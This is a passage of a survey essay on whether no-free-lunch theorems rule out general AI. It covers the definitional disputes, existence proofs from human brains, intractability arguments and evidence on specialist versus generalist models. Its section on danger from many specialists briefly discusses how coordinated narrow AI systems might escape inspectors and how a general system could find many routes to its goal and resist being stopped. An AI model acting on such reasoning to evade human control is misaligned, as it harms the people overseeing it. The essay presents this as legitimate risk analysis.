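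They find definitions of general intelligence that cover everything computable infeasible. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and also argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none for each task. They reject definitions tied to human abilities as inconsistent, because human abilities are not general, and reject definitions limited to economically valuable work as inconsistent too. They also reject definitions based on performance if the list of tasks to test would never end.

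The objection to infeasible definitions is strong against anyone who demands mastery of every task, but weaker against Legg and Hutter, whom the paper places in that category. Their formula scores any agent, however limited, and does not set a target that a machine has to reach. An agent also would not have to divide its energy equally among environments, since most have so little weight that it could ignore them.

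The paper also misreads Legg and Hutter, saying that they speak of universal intelligence because human intelligence is "far too limited". In the original, those words describe the view that a machine is intelligent only if it displays properties we associate with human intelligence. The paper's table of failed definitions also lists twice a sentence from OpenAI's charter about systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One entry credits it to other researchers and rejects it as inconsistent, while the other credits it to OpenAI and rejects it as impossible to assess. A definition can fail in two ways, but the duplicate suggests the survey needed more checking.

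The charge of inconsistency depends entirely on the word "general". If OpenAI had called its goal "broad economic competence", the definition would pass that test and still describe the same machine. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this complaint and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. Someone who thinks people are general may set out to imitate people and neglect useful things that no person can do. That is a sensible reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that the old one is impossible.

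Their replacement is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They acknowledge that this resembles Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but object to his use of human intelligence as the benchmark. They do not specify what makes a task useful, so their own definition is not yet easy to assess either.

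### How much of the dispute is about words

LeCun says openly that much of his disagreement is about the word "general". In an interview published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he repeats that there can never be a completely general intelligence because of the no-free-lunch theorems, and adds, "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". He also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains". A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum discussion of his views, calls a position close to his a "purely terminological complaint".

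LeCun and his co-authors reject the term AGI, but the machine they recommend instead, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, would be more capable. Many definitions of AGI require only that a system match people across the range of things humans can do. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would be able to learn to surpass people across that range and then go beyond it. If such a machine is possible, the theorems do not rule out the abilities that people worry about, whether or not anyone calls it general.

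The real part of the disagreement concerns engineering and timing. The Decoder reports that LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", while Legg said the same month that a "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. Even here, LeCun and Hassabis are closer than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos a month later that both men had separately said that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence. No-free-lunch theorems cannot settle when that might change, since they are not about any particular design.

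The choice of word also does not determine how worried to be. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that humans are not general intelligences, and Yampolskiy even cites LeCun's optic nerve example as evidence. LeCun concludes that researchers should drop the term AGI, and he expects people to remain in charge of machines smarter than they are. Yampolskiy keeps the term for something far beyond human ability, which he concludes people will have even less chance of controlling.

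## Human intelligence as proof that the theorems permit it

People learn from experience, whether or not they count as general intelligences. Anyone who thinks the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a machine with the same abilities has to explain why the theorems did not rule out people. Yudkowsky makes this point in his Arbital article. It is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an example already exists.

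### The argument premise by premise

The proof has three premises.

1. The theorems apply to every learner, brains included.
2. Brains nevertheless do induction well in the actual world.
3. The theorems do not distinguish brains from machines.

The first two premises imply that a learner can do well in the actual world without violating any of the theorems. All three together imply that no such theorem rules out a machine doing as well.

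Premises 1 and 3 come from how the proofs work. If the bakery customer writes her rule for predicting loaves as a computer program, the program makes the same predictions and has the same average score.

The diagonal construction is a partial exception because it defeats only computable predictors, so it applies to brains only if some program could make the same predictions. If no program could, human success would not show that a computable learner can succeed. But the construction yields only one sequence on which a given predictor fails, and nobody has shown that the actual world is such a sequence for every machine.

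Premise 2 is about what people have already done. Farmers have learned when to sow, and children have learned to talk. A theorem that made such learning impossible would have prevented it in the past too, though a sceptic may still doubt that these successes will continue.

The theorems also permit success in a more trivial way, since for any problem, a learner with the right answers built in makes no errors. But nobody would know which answers to build in. People are a more useful example because they have mastered many problems that their ancestors never met, without being born with the answers.

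Yudkowsky also says the opposing argument proves too much, meaning that its reasoning would also lead to a false conclusion. Suppose someone argues that no learner does well on every problem, that a machine is a learner, and that a machine therefore cannot have the kind of intelligence people worry about. A brain is also a learner, so the same reasoning would imply that people cannot have that intelligence either.

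A defender of the argument can accept that it applies to human brains too, as LeCun does when he says that human intelligence is not general. But then the argument gives no reason to expect machines to be less capable than people. To conclude that AI is safe, the defender would also have to claim that a machine is harmless unless it is more general than a human.

### Impossibility results that do bind the real world

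Yudkowsky accepts that some results of this kind impose real limits. His example is the second law of thermodynamics, which he counts as a no-free-lunch theorem and which does rule out perpetual motion machines. Pointing out that the real world is a special case is therefore not enough to dismiss an impossibility result, because the result may hold in that case too.

If something already does what a theorem supposedly forbids, either the theorem is false or somebody has misapplied it. Nature contains billions of working brains but, as far as anyone knows, no perpetual motion machines. The lack of an example does not prove that something is impossible, though, since there were no aeroplanes in 1800.

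### What the proof leaves open

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, but not which design would work or when somebody would find it. Brains leave the same questions open about AI. A neural network trained on text has a different bias from a brain, so the brain's success does not guarantee the network's.

Human brains show, at most, that a machine could match people, although Boaz Barak points out that simulating a larger and faster population of average humans would already speed up science. The theorems set no ceiling at the human level, since they allow a perfect score on any given problem. Byrnes, in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, sees no reason to think that even his imagined community of sped-up, self-copying researchers comes near the limit. But a learner that the theorems allow may still be impossible to build for other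 reasons.

### Where a machine would get its bias

People owe much of their inductive bias to evolution, which took billions of years and tested an enormous number of organisms. Engineers cannot repeat that search, so one could object that the human example shows only what a learner can do once it has the right bias, and that a machine has no way to get one.

Natural selection, which produced this bias, is also a search, so Wolpert and Macready's theorem applies to it. Averaged over every possible way that genes could affect survival, selection would do no better than trying genomes at random. It worked on Earth because similar genomes tend to produce similar organisms, so genomes close to a successful one are more likely than random ones to succeed. Evolution is therefore a second example of a method that succeeds because its problem has structure.

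A machine also does not have to start where evolution did, because its designers can build in some of what they know about the world. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, cites convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. The Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, proposes more generally that networks with many layers can learn the functions that matter in nature, including those behind vision, movement and language, because these functions combine a small number of reusable parts. If so, designers could use one bias for many kinds of problem.

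Human data are another source. Evolution has fitted human brains to the world, and a program that learns from people's writing can pick up some of that fit. Goldblum and colleagues found, for example, that even untrained versions of GPT-2 slightly preferred simple sequences, and that training on human text made this preference much stronger. This shortcut is limited because much of what people know how to do, such as keeping their balance, never gets written down.

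None of this shows that engineers will find a bias good enough to match people. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find one, but he knows of no proof that it is mathematically impossible.

### Whether brains are computers

Landgrebe and Smith deny that a computer could do what a brain does. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they write that the brain and the "mind-body continuum" are not machines of any kind. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument as follows. To match human intelligence, engineers would have to emulate the brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and mathematics cannot provide such a model of any complex system. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is anything beyond it.

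Landgrebe and Smith argue that averaging a complex system's behaviour over space and time loses information, and that what the system does next depends on more than its last step or two. Statistical models that rely on averages or short histories therefore fail on such systems.

Even if all this is right, the no-free-lunch theorems are not the obstacle to general AI. The average-case theorem applies to any rule that turns data into predictions, whether or not a computer could follow it. Landgrebe and Smith challenge the further inference that because the theorems permit general intelligence, a computer could achieve it.

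Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that nobody knows how to model complex systems fully with today's mathematics, not that nobody ever could. They offer no proof of the stronger claim like the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They answer that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority.

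Rapaport also doubts that a perfect model is necessary. People understand one another, drive cars and deal with a complicated world using very incomplete models of it, so a machine might manage with them too. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines among the complex systems that mathematics cannot fully analyse, but Rapaport points out that engineers still build steam engines.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that approximations are not enough, because any approximate model of a complex system diverges exponentially from the real system. This is a good reason to doubt that software could predict what a particular person will say next month. But a weather simulation that cannot forecast the weather on a given day next year can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a machine that matches people at learning has to behave intelligently, but not exactly as a particular person would.

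They also compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison would be apt if nature contained no intelligence. They could answer that a brain is not a machine and so is not a counterexample, but they would then have to show that brains do something computers cannot. Doubting that the brain literally computes is not enough. In *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley* on The Brains Blog, a philosopher who has that doubt sees no reason to deny that computer models can calculate a function that neuroscientists use to describe neural activity.

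### Whether anyone could find the program in time

A third objection grants that a program with human-like behaviour exists but denies that anyone could find it by learning from data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) take this position in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They assume for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" to make the point that a program that is possible in principle may still be out of reach in practice.

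Cognitive scientists generally assume that the brain's processes finish in a realistic amount of time. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this the Tractable Cognition thesis. Van Rooij and colleagues can accept it because their theorem is about finding a program, which is a different task from running one.

A problem of size n is *tractable* if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which no computer could carry out.

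To make the task exact, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program, within some limit on length, that picks a behaviour a person might show in a given situation. The program need only do slightly better than chance, and her method need only have a small probability of finding such a program. The margin over chance and the probability may both shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of the situations' size.

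They prove that even this is intractable. The proof relies on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, who showed that another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is intractable.

1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
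2. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours, and run her method on them.
3. She could repeat this several times, test each resulting program on new questions, and keep the best.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, the answers are predictable. If it doesn't, they almost certainly are not.
5. She would then have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is none, her fast learning method cannot exist.

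Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will go wrong in exponentially many situations, even after improvements. They conclude the same about individual abilities such as language and perception.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy accepts that the theorem is true of some problem, but denies that the problem is learning to behave like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr Ingenia's task with examples of human behaviour, but their proof requires her method to work on examples from any source that a program can sample quickly. The theorem therefore implies that every fast learning method fails on some source of data, which researchers had known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is such a source.

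To show that something has gone wrong in the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the category of an ImageNet photograph", every step stays the same, and the conclusion is that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks learned to do so more than a decade ago. A similar substitution would imply that learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey is intractable. Like Yudkowsky, Guerzhoy is objecting that an argument proves too much.

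The low standard of success supports the same conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues represent behaviours as strings of bits, so "chance" is the probability that a random string encodes something a person might do. If most strings are gibberish, a program that answers "I don't know" to everything would easily beat chance on human data. The standard is hard to meet only because the method must also meet it on every other source of data.

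An example of an unlearnable source is a bakery that stamps each loaf with a serial number. The baker runs the number through a cipher with a secret 256-bit key, and makes the loaf nourishing if the result is even. A short program that contains the key can predict whether each loaf is nourishing. But a customer without the key would have about 10⁷⁷ keys to try, and if the cipher is sound, she won't do noticeably better than guessing, however many loaves she examines.

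This example also shows how the theorem differs from the no-free-lunch theorem and its uniform average.

| | Average-case no-free-lunch theorem | Theorem of van Rooij and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | Every possible labelling | Every source of data that a program can sample quickly |
| How the problems count | All equally | Only the hardest one matters |
| Why learning fails | The examples carry no information about unseen cases | A short rule may exist, but finding it takes too long |
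| Does a preference for short programs help? | Yes, if simple problems are more likely | Not enough, because the search for the program is what takes too long |

Van Rooij and colleagues thus have an advantage over those who rely on the uniform average. They do not have to claim that the world has no patterns, and Solomonoff induction does not answer their argument, since nobody can compute it. But neither argument shows that what holds for a very large class of problems also holds for the ones people face. The Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, included the qualification that learning a model of human cognition is this hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Such assumptions are an inductive bias, which every practical learner has.

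Real cases of an intractable problem are often easier than the worst ones. Guerzhoy's example is deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, which is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but easy if each condition mentions only two variables. Arbital's example is finding a protein's lowest-energy shape, which is, roughly speaking, intractable in the worst case. Living things nevertheless use proteins that fold reliably, and some proteins never reach their lowest-energy shape.

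People sometimes encrypt messages, and no learner could predict the encrypted text from the original message if the key is missing from the data. A defender of the theorem might cite this as human behaviour that a machine cannot learn. Guerzhoy replies that anyone can make a learning problem impossible by leaving out the crucial information, and that such a problem is of little interest. Other people could not predict the encrypted text either, so a machine that failed to would still match them.

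Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. To prove or disprove this, someone would have to define "human-like" exactly, describe the structure of human behaviour mathematically, and allow for the biases that a learner might have.

### The exchange since 2024

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij's group does not appear to have answered it in print. In another article that year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, Van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys and cite the 2024 paper as the reason. Van Rooij told Radboud University, her employer, that scientists cannot treat AI as a "cheat code".

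Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses a version of the existence proof against claims of intractability. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is an intractable problem, he argues, then either supposedly intractable problems have fast solutions after all, contrary to what most computer scientists believe, or an exponentially unlikely event took place here. People would not notice how unlikely the event was, because only a planet where it happened has anyone to wonder about it. Guerzhoy finds the first possibility easier to believe.

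His argument is weaker than it looks, because intractability is about how the required computation grows as a problem gets larger, and one success on one planet is little evidence about that growth. He also doesn't need to doubt a central assumption of computer science, since his own earlier reply offers a simpler explanation, that producing human-level intelligence is not one of the hard cases. If our planet was lucky, human existence would be very weak evidence of how long a blind search for intelligence usually takes, which matters to the objection about evolution. But even an extremely lucky example shows that the no-free-lunch theorems permit what people do.

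## Whether limited resources force intelligent systems to specialise

Some people who reject the uniform average still doubt that one machine could do well at everything people do. They argue that a learner has limited memory, data and energy, and that whatever it uses for one task it cannot use for another. They conclude that a system that covers many tasks will do each of them worse than a system built for that task alone.

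The no-free-lunch theorem does not show that limited resources force intelligent systems to specialise. Its proof would hold even for a learner with unlimited memory, time and energy, because the trade-off is between different ways the world could be. Chess and translation are tasks in the same world, and a learner can be right about both. Suppose a customer uses two bakeries, one where the dark loaves are nourishing and one where the pale loaves are. The theorem does not imply that learning the rule for the second bakery makes her worse at choosing in the first. That would happen only if her memory had room for just one rule.

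*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a general model that predicts as well as possible across a mixture of tasks also matches every specialist on each task in the mixture. Breadth reduces skill only when the model falls short of that ideal, for example because it is too small.

The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* says that applying the theorem to real systems requires adding a limit on something physical, such as training time, budget or the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With such a limit, some specialist can probably beat the generalist on any given task. But the argument doesn't establish how large the specialist's advantage would be, and a machine that was one per cent worse than every specialist would still be formidable.

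Training one system on several tasks can greatly reduce its performance when the tasks have nothing in common. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, had a small network memorise two made-up phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the books did not overlap and training time was short, accuracy was highest if the network spent 20 to 40 per cent of its training on both books and then split into two copies, each trained on one book. More joint training lowered accuracy because one network could not hold both books. When the books were identical, splitting never helped.

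### Bias, niches and bets

An early version of the argument appears in *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), which collects reasons to doubt that a learning machine could keep improving itself without limit. One of them, which Hall called the argument from inductive bias, appears in Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought* (2004). Every learner needs a bias, and faster and more effective learning requires a stronger one. But a stronger bias narrows the range of things the learner can learn, and makes it more likely to settle on an answer that is better than similar answers but still far from the best. On this argument, any learner good enough to be useful has a limited range.

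The argument that limited resources force specialisation is weakest where it infers that a system with a strong bias can handle only a narrow range of problems. A preference for short explanations is a strong bias, yet it helps with many unrelated problems.

Hall reported the argument in order to answer it. He wrote that individual people often have the wrong bias and never gain the insight they need, but a scientific community can try many biases until one fits some part of reality. Anyone who can build a machine as intelligent as a person can build a community of such machines. Hall also saw no upper bound on what science can learn. That goes too far, because a community is also a learner, so the theorems apply to it. His reply is better against the argument from scarcity, since a community has more memory and more lifetimes to learn in than any of its members.

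The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in 2017 that a superintelligence would be a free lunch. He compared it to an imaginary organism that outdoes every species in its own habitat, hardier than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and a better hunter than a pack of orcas. Such an organism could not exist, because adapting to one habitat reduces fitness in others. Hoel thinks the same holds for brains and neural networks, and that specialists would outcompete any generalist that did appear. He knows that the theorem ignores how likely each problem is, so he treats it as one illustration of a wider principle.

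Hoel's analogy is persuasive against a machine that is best at everything, but less so against one that is better than people at most things. A system must get worse at some tasks to improve at others only if it already does as well as its resources allow, and nobody has shown that people are near that limit. Hall describes a biological example that is hard to reconcile with the analogy. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about five million years ago, yet humans now live all over the planet, while chimpanzees are an endangered species. A commenter on the 2014 forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* adds that people took up chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced any animal specialised for them. Hoel has since said that he expects AI of roughly human breadth in his lifetime, but not superintelligence.

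Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and AI, made a more careful case on a 2022 podcast, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards grants that the theorem covers bizarre tasks nobody wants done, that people prove human breadth is possible, and that somewhat greater breadth may be possible. But he says designers eventually have to decide "where your system is actually going to place its bets". He doubts that any single system will ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about Grandma's latest visit, though he admits he has no mathematical proof. His concessions also leave room for a machine as broad as a person, which is all that the standard reply about danger requires.

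### The 2026 case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the theorem, but most of their case that "specialization wins" rests on limited resources. An organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal set for any one of them, and competition likewise eliminates firms that fall short in their own market. Training one network on several tasks can help if the tasks share structure. Otherwise, the tasks may compete for the network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its parameters, which researchers call negative transfer. The paper's main example of success is AlphaFold, a program that only predicts protein structures. They argue that an AI that had to fold laundry as well as predict protein structures would probably not match a specialist at either.

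Goldfeder and colleagues accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. This history seems to count against their case for specialisation, but they reply that a system will still gain from working only on proteins, even though its designers may need to know less and less about proteins.

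The paper's conclusion is more modest than the word "wins" suggests, because it makes an exception for a system that sends each task to a different specialised part of itself, as some large models already do. It also recommends combining specialists into larger systems where needed. Users could give such a system tasks as different as predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry. The paper therefore offers advice on how to organise a broad system internally, and does not show that building one is impossible.

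### Building the tool instead of doing the task

Byrnes answers Richards by rewording his list. He imagines a system that can *build* one system to fold proteins, another to manage traffic and another to manufacture materials, instead of a system that does all three jobs itself. If somebody asked a machine with human breadth to fold a protein and it didn't know how, it could download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold did not exist, it could read the textbooks and try to invent it.

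Working out what kind of system would do a job, and then building it, takes much the same skills whatever the job, even though jobs such as folding proteins and directing traffic themselves take quite different skills. Byrnes says that with 30 years, the relevant scientific literature, a laboratory and money to hire staff, the mathematician John von Neumann could "maybe" have managed any of the jobs on the list.

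According to a comment on *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a chess program can beat a general game-playing program on the same hardware because it stores a table of good opening moves. Somebody had to work those moves out, and a general program that learned the rules of chess could work them out for itself and then play just as well. It could not store tables for every possible game, but it would need them only for the games it had to play.

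*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises a difficulty for this reply. Being able to write a program for any field may itself require the broad understanding whose feasibility is in question. If so, building tools is not an easy route to a general system, but it is still a possible one, because the people who built AlphaFold had only an ordinary ability to work out for themselves how proteins fold.

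### The price of pooling

A developer could instead build the specialists separately and combine them. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses a simple model to show how this might fail. Suppose an AI has a social, a spatial and a scientific ability, each scored out of 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. Suppose also that the three designs in the table are equally hard to build.

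| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most lopsided design gives the most power for the effort. A developer might then try to combine it with a second specialist that scores 5, 100 and 5. If the two worked together perfectly, the pair would score 100, 100 and 5, with a power of 50,000. But if they interfered with each other, they might score only 21, 21 and 5, with a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone and takes twice the effort. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which outcome is more realistic for a given pair of systems.

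A commenter illustrates the difficulty with Columbus, who had to divide his time between seeking money from royalty, inspecting ships and testing his crew. A separate expert could have advised him on each task, but someone would still have had to weigh the advice.

Extra resources can partly offset the disadvantage of being a generalist. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* points out that specialists can improve only so far. For example, no program can do arithmetic with more than 100 per cent accuracy. Once a specialist is close to its limit, a generalist with more resources can catch up.

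### Three designs on one budget

Whether it is better to train a system broadly with a fixed amount of computing time depends on how many jobs come up and how much they have in common. Suppose a firm has 120 hours of computing time, and customers may ask it for any of twelve jobs. A system trained for *x* hours on a job scores *x*/(*x* + 10) on it, so 10 hours give 50 per cent and 90 hours give 90 per cent. The firm can choose between three designs.

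- A single specialist spends all 120 hours on one job.
- A pool of twelve specialists spends 10 hours on each job.
- A tool-builder spends 60 hours learning how to build systems in general, waits to see which jobs customers want, and divides the other 60 hours among those.

The table gives the average score on the jobs customers request, assuming the single specialist's job is always one of them. The tool-builder's score depends on how much its general skill adds to each later hour.

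| Design | One job | Three jobs | Twelve jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single specialist | 92% | 31% | 8% |
| Pool | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tool-builder, skill adds nothing | 86% | 67% | 33% |
| Tool-builder, each later hour worth two | 92% | 80% | 50% |
| Tool-builder, each later hour worth four | 96% | 89% | 67% |

If the general skill doubles the value of an hour, the tool-builder matches the specialist when customers want one job, matches the pool when they want all twelve, and beats both when they want three. Even if the skill is useless, the tool-builder still beats the pool when customers want three jobs, because it spends no hours on jobs that nobody wants. Unlike the tool-builder, the specialists are ready as soon as a customer asks, an advantage that the table leaves out.

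Once the customer has chosen a job, the tool-builder becomes a specialist, scoring 96 per cent by spending all its remaining hours on that job. Its score is therefore consistent with the claim that some specialist can match any generalist on a given job.

Seto and colleagues tested a pool of specialised models that began with shared general training. They sorted web text into 16 clusters by subject and trained one model on all of it for a time. Then they made 16 copies, trained each on a different cluster, and had a router send each new text to the copy whose cluster it most resembled. For comparison, they trained a single model on all the text throughout, using the same total amount of training.

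The models had 1.3 billion parameters each, and the training budget was 720 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The shared stage took 340 billion, which left about 24 billion for each copy. On five specialised collections, including legal texts and scientific papers, the pool's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was on average 9.33 per cent lower than the single model's. In a separate test of general question-answering, pools beat single models of the same size by 1.5 to 2 per cent. But specialists that skipped the shared stage did much worse than the single model, so general training had made the pool's later, narrower training more effective.

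The pool also used more storage, since 16 copies have 16 times as many parameters as one. The computation per question stayed about the same because only one copy answers each question. When the researchers allowed only two copies per task, accuracy fell by about one to three percentage points.

A single broad model can need less storage than several specialised ones. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used 774 training runs to estimate how much larger a language model must be, and how much more text it needs, to learn more languages. To cover four times as many without getting worse at any, a model has to be about 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text, which takes about 3.8 times as much computation. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need slightly more training computation, at four times the original amount, and four times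 the storage, though each answer would take less computation. The broad model needs 32 per cent less text per language because training on one language improves performance in others.

### Broad and specialised models since 2025

Specialised models have won several recent comparisons. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) reports that a small vision model trained on the space where it will work can beat models that were trained on internet data and cost four times as much to run. However, each new space needs its own model. In *Medmarks* (2026), medical language models beat the general models they were built from on most health datasets. One of them, Baichuan M3, scored 0.57 on open-ended tasks, against 0.52 for Qwen3. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) ranks OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, above the other systems, but also cites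 a study in which general models beat specialised tools on medical benchmarks.

General models have won other comparisons with specialists, sometimes by a wide margin. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large model for many sciences with a biology specialist trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence test and the specialist scored 2.57. On a protein function test, they scored 72.70 and 19.79. The general model's developers reported these figures themselves, and their model was much larger than the specialist. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because developers had built the medical models from outdated general ones.

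Other results fall in between. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical articles, only one pair of general and specialised models differed significantly. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2 per cent. MedGemma did well on factual questions but scored 81.7 per cent on planning a patient's care, where the best general models reached about 96. According to *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), models specialised in medical images also perform poorly on rare kinds of image.

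Much of the disagreement comes from comparing systems with different resources. When size and training budget are equal, as in Seto and colleagues' experiment, specialising brings a real but fairly small gain. A much larger general model can eliminate that gain. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) predicts that specialised training will keep losing value as general models improve, since two trillion tokens of training data already include a great deal of text from most fields. That trend is not guaranteed, and a specialist's advantage should last longest in fields that the web covers badly.

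Few of these specialists are narrow in the way AlphaFold is, because most began as general models. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends mixing specialised data into a model's initial training instead of saving it for the end. This worked in all three fields tested, which ranged from symbolic music to mathematical proofs, and the specialised share could be as small as 1 to 5 per cent. Longpre and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch on one language overtook one that started from multilingual training, but only after 144 to 283 billion tokens. The evidence therefore favours adding a speciality to a broad base over training a specialist from scratch, at least for language.

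### Danger from many specialists

Even if scarcity does favour specialists, and advanced AI arrives as thousands of narrow systems, the danger would remain, because a system may not need broad abilities to do great harm. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests that the most dangerous AI might have only a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one field. One commenter gives weapon and virus design as examples, and expects such a tool to fall into the wrong hands eventually. Another points out that the person using a narrow tool supplies the breadth it lacks.

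A reply in the same discussion gives the best reason to fear generalists more. A narrow system has only one way to reach its goal and fails if that doesn't work, while a general system can search through many. People would therefore have a better chance of stopping a narrow system that acted on its own. That advantage would disappear if a human group did the searching and used the narrow system for one step of its plan.

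Specialised systems would also be joined together if that were useful, as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend for science and medicine. Inspectors who tested each specialist alone might then find nothing alarming, because the ability to plan across fields would lie in whatever coordinated them. One commenter thinks people could corner a single machine that excelled at making paperclips but was mediocre at mining and research, whereas a horde of machines with different strengths would be much harder to stop. Another replies that nobody really knows.

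Hall argued that machines would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a scientific community, before they could improve themselves without limit. He concluded that any such takeoff would be slower than people had imagined, and he took some comfort from this. The delay would be short, however, if the first machine to reach that level could copy itself.

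## How today's AI systems compare with people at induction

The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out human-level induction, since human brains achieve it. Human-level induction means learning from experience as well as people do on the problems people face. Whether any machine has reached that level is an empirical question. High marks on a law or medical exam are poor evidence, because the answers may have been in the system's training data. A better test is to give people and machines the same unfamiliar problem and compare how well they infer the rule behind it.

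### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*. It has two successors. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on the tests and describes all three in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 gives a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, with vertical blue bars on a black background.

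| | Blue bars, from left to right | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 cells, 3 cells | The 3-cell bar turns red |
| Example 2 | 5 cells, 3 cells, 1 cell | The 5-cell bar turns red |
| Test | 2 cells, 4 cells, 3 cells | ? |

The rule "the rightmost bar turns red" fits example 1 but not example 2. "Every bar of three or more cells turns red" also fails on example 2, because a three-cell bar stays blue there. "The longest bar turns red" fits both, so the solver should turn the four-cell bar red.

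Other answers are also logically possible. A ten-by-ten grid in ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, and for each output there is a rule that fits both examples and produces it. People ignore nearly all of these rules because of their inductive bias. Chollet built the puzzles around what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the assumption that objects hold together and a basic sense of geometry. The puzzles are therefore a selection of problems that suits human biases, as a test of human-level induction requires.

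People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, each combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds. More than 400 untrained participants tried the new puzzles, and the organisers kept only the puzzles that people could solve.

### How machines caught up on the puzzles

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's private test set with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more text brought little improvement. Progress came from methods that let a model keep working on a puzzle after seeing it. One of these, test-time training, adjusts the model's parameters on the puzzle's own examples. It raised the best score in the 2024 competition to 53.5 per cent, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, although *The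 ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a score of 55.5 per cent for one team. The other advance came from reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

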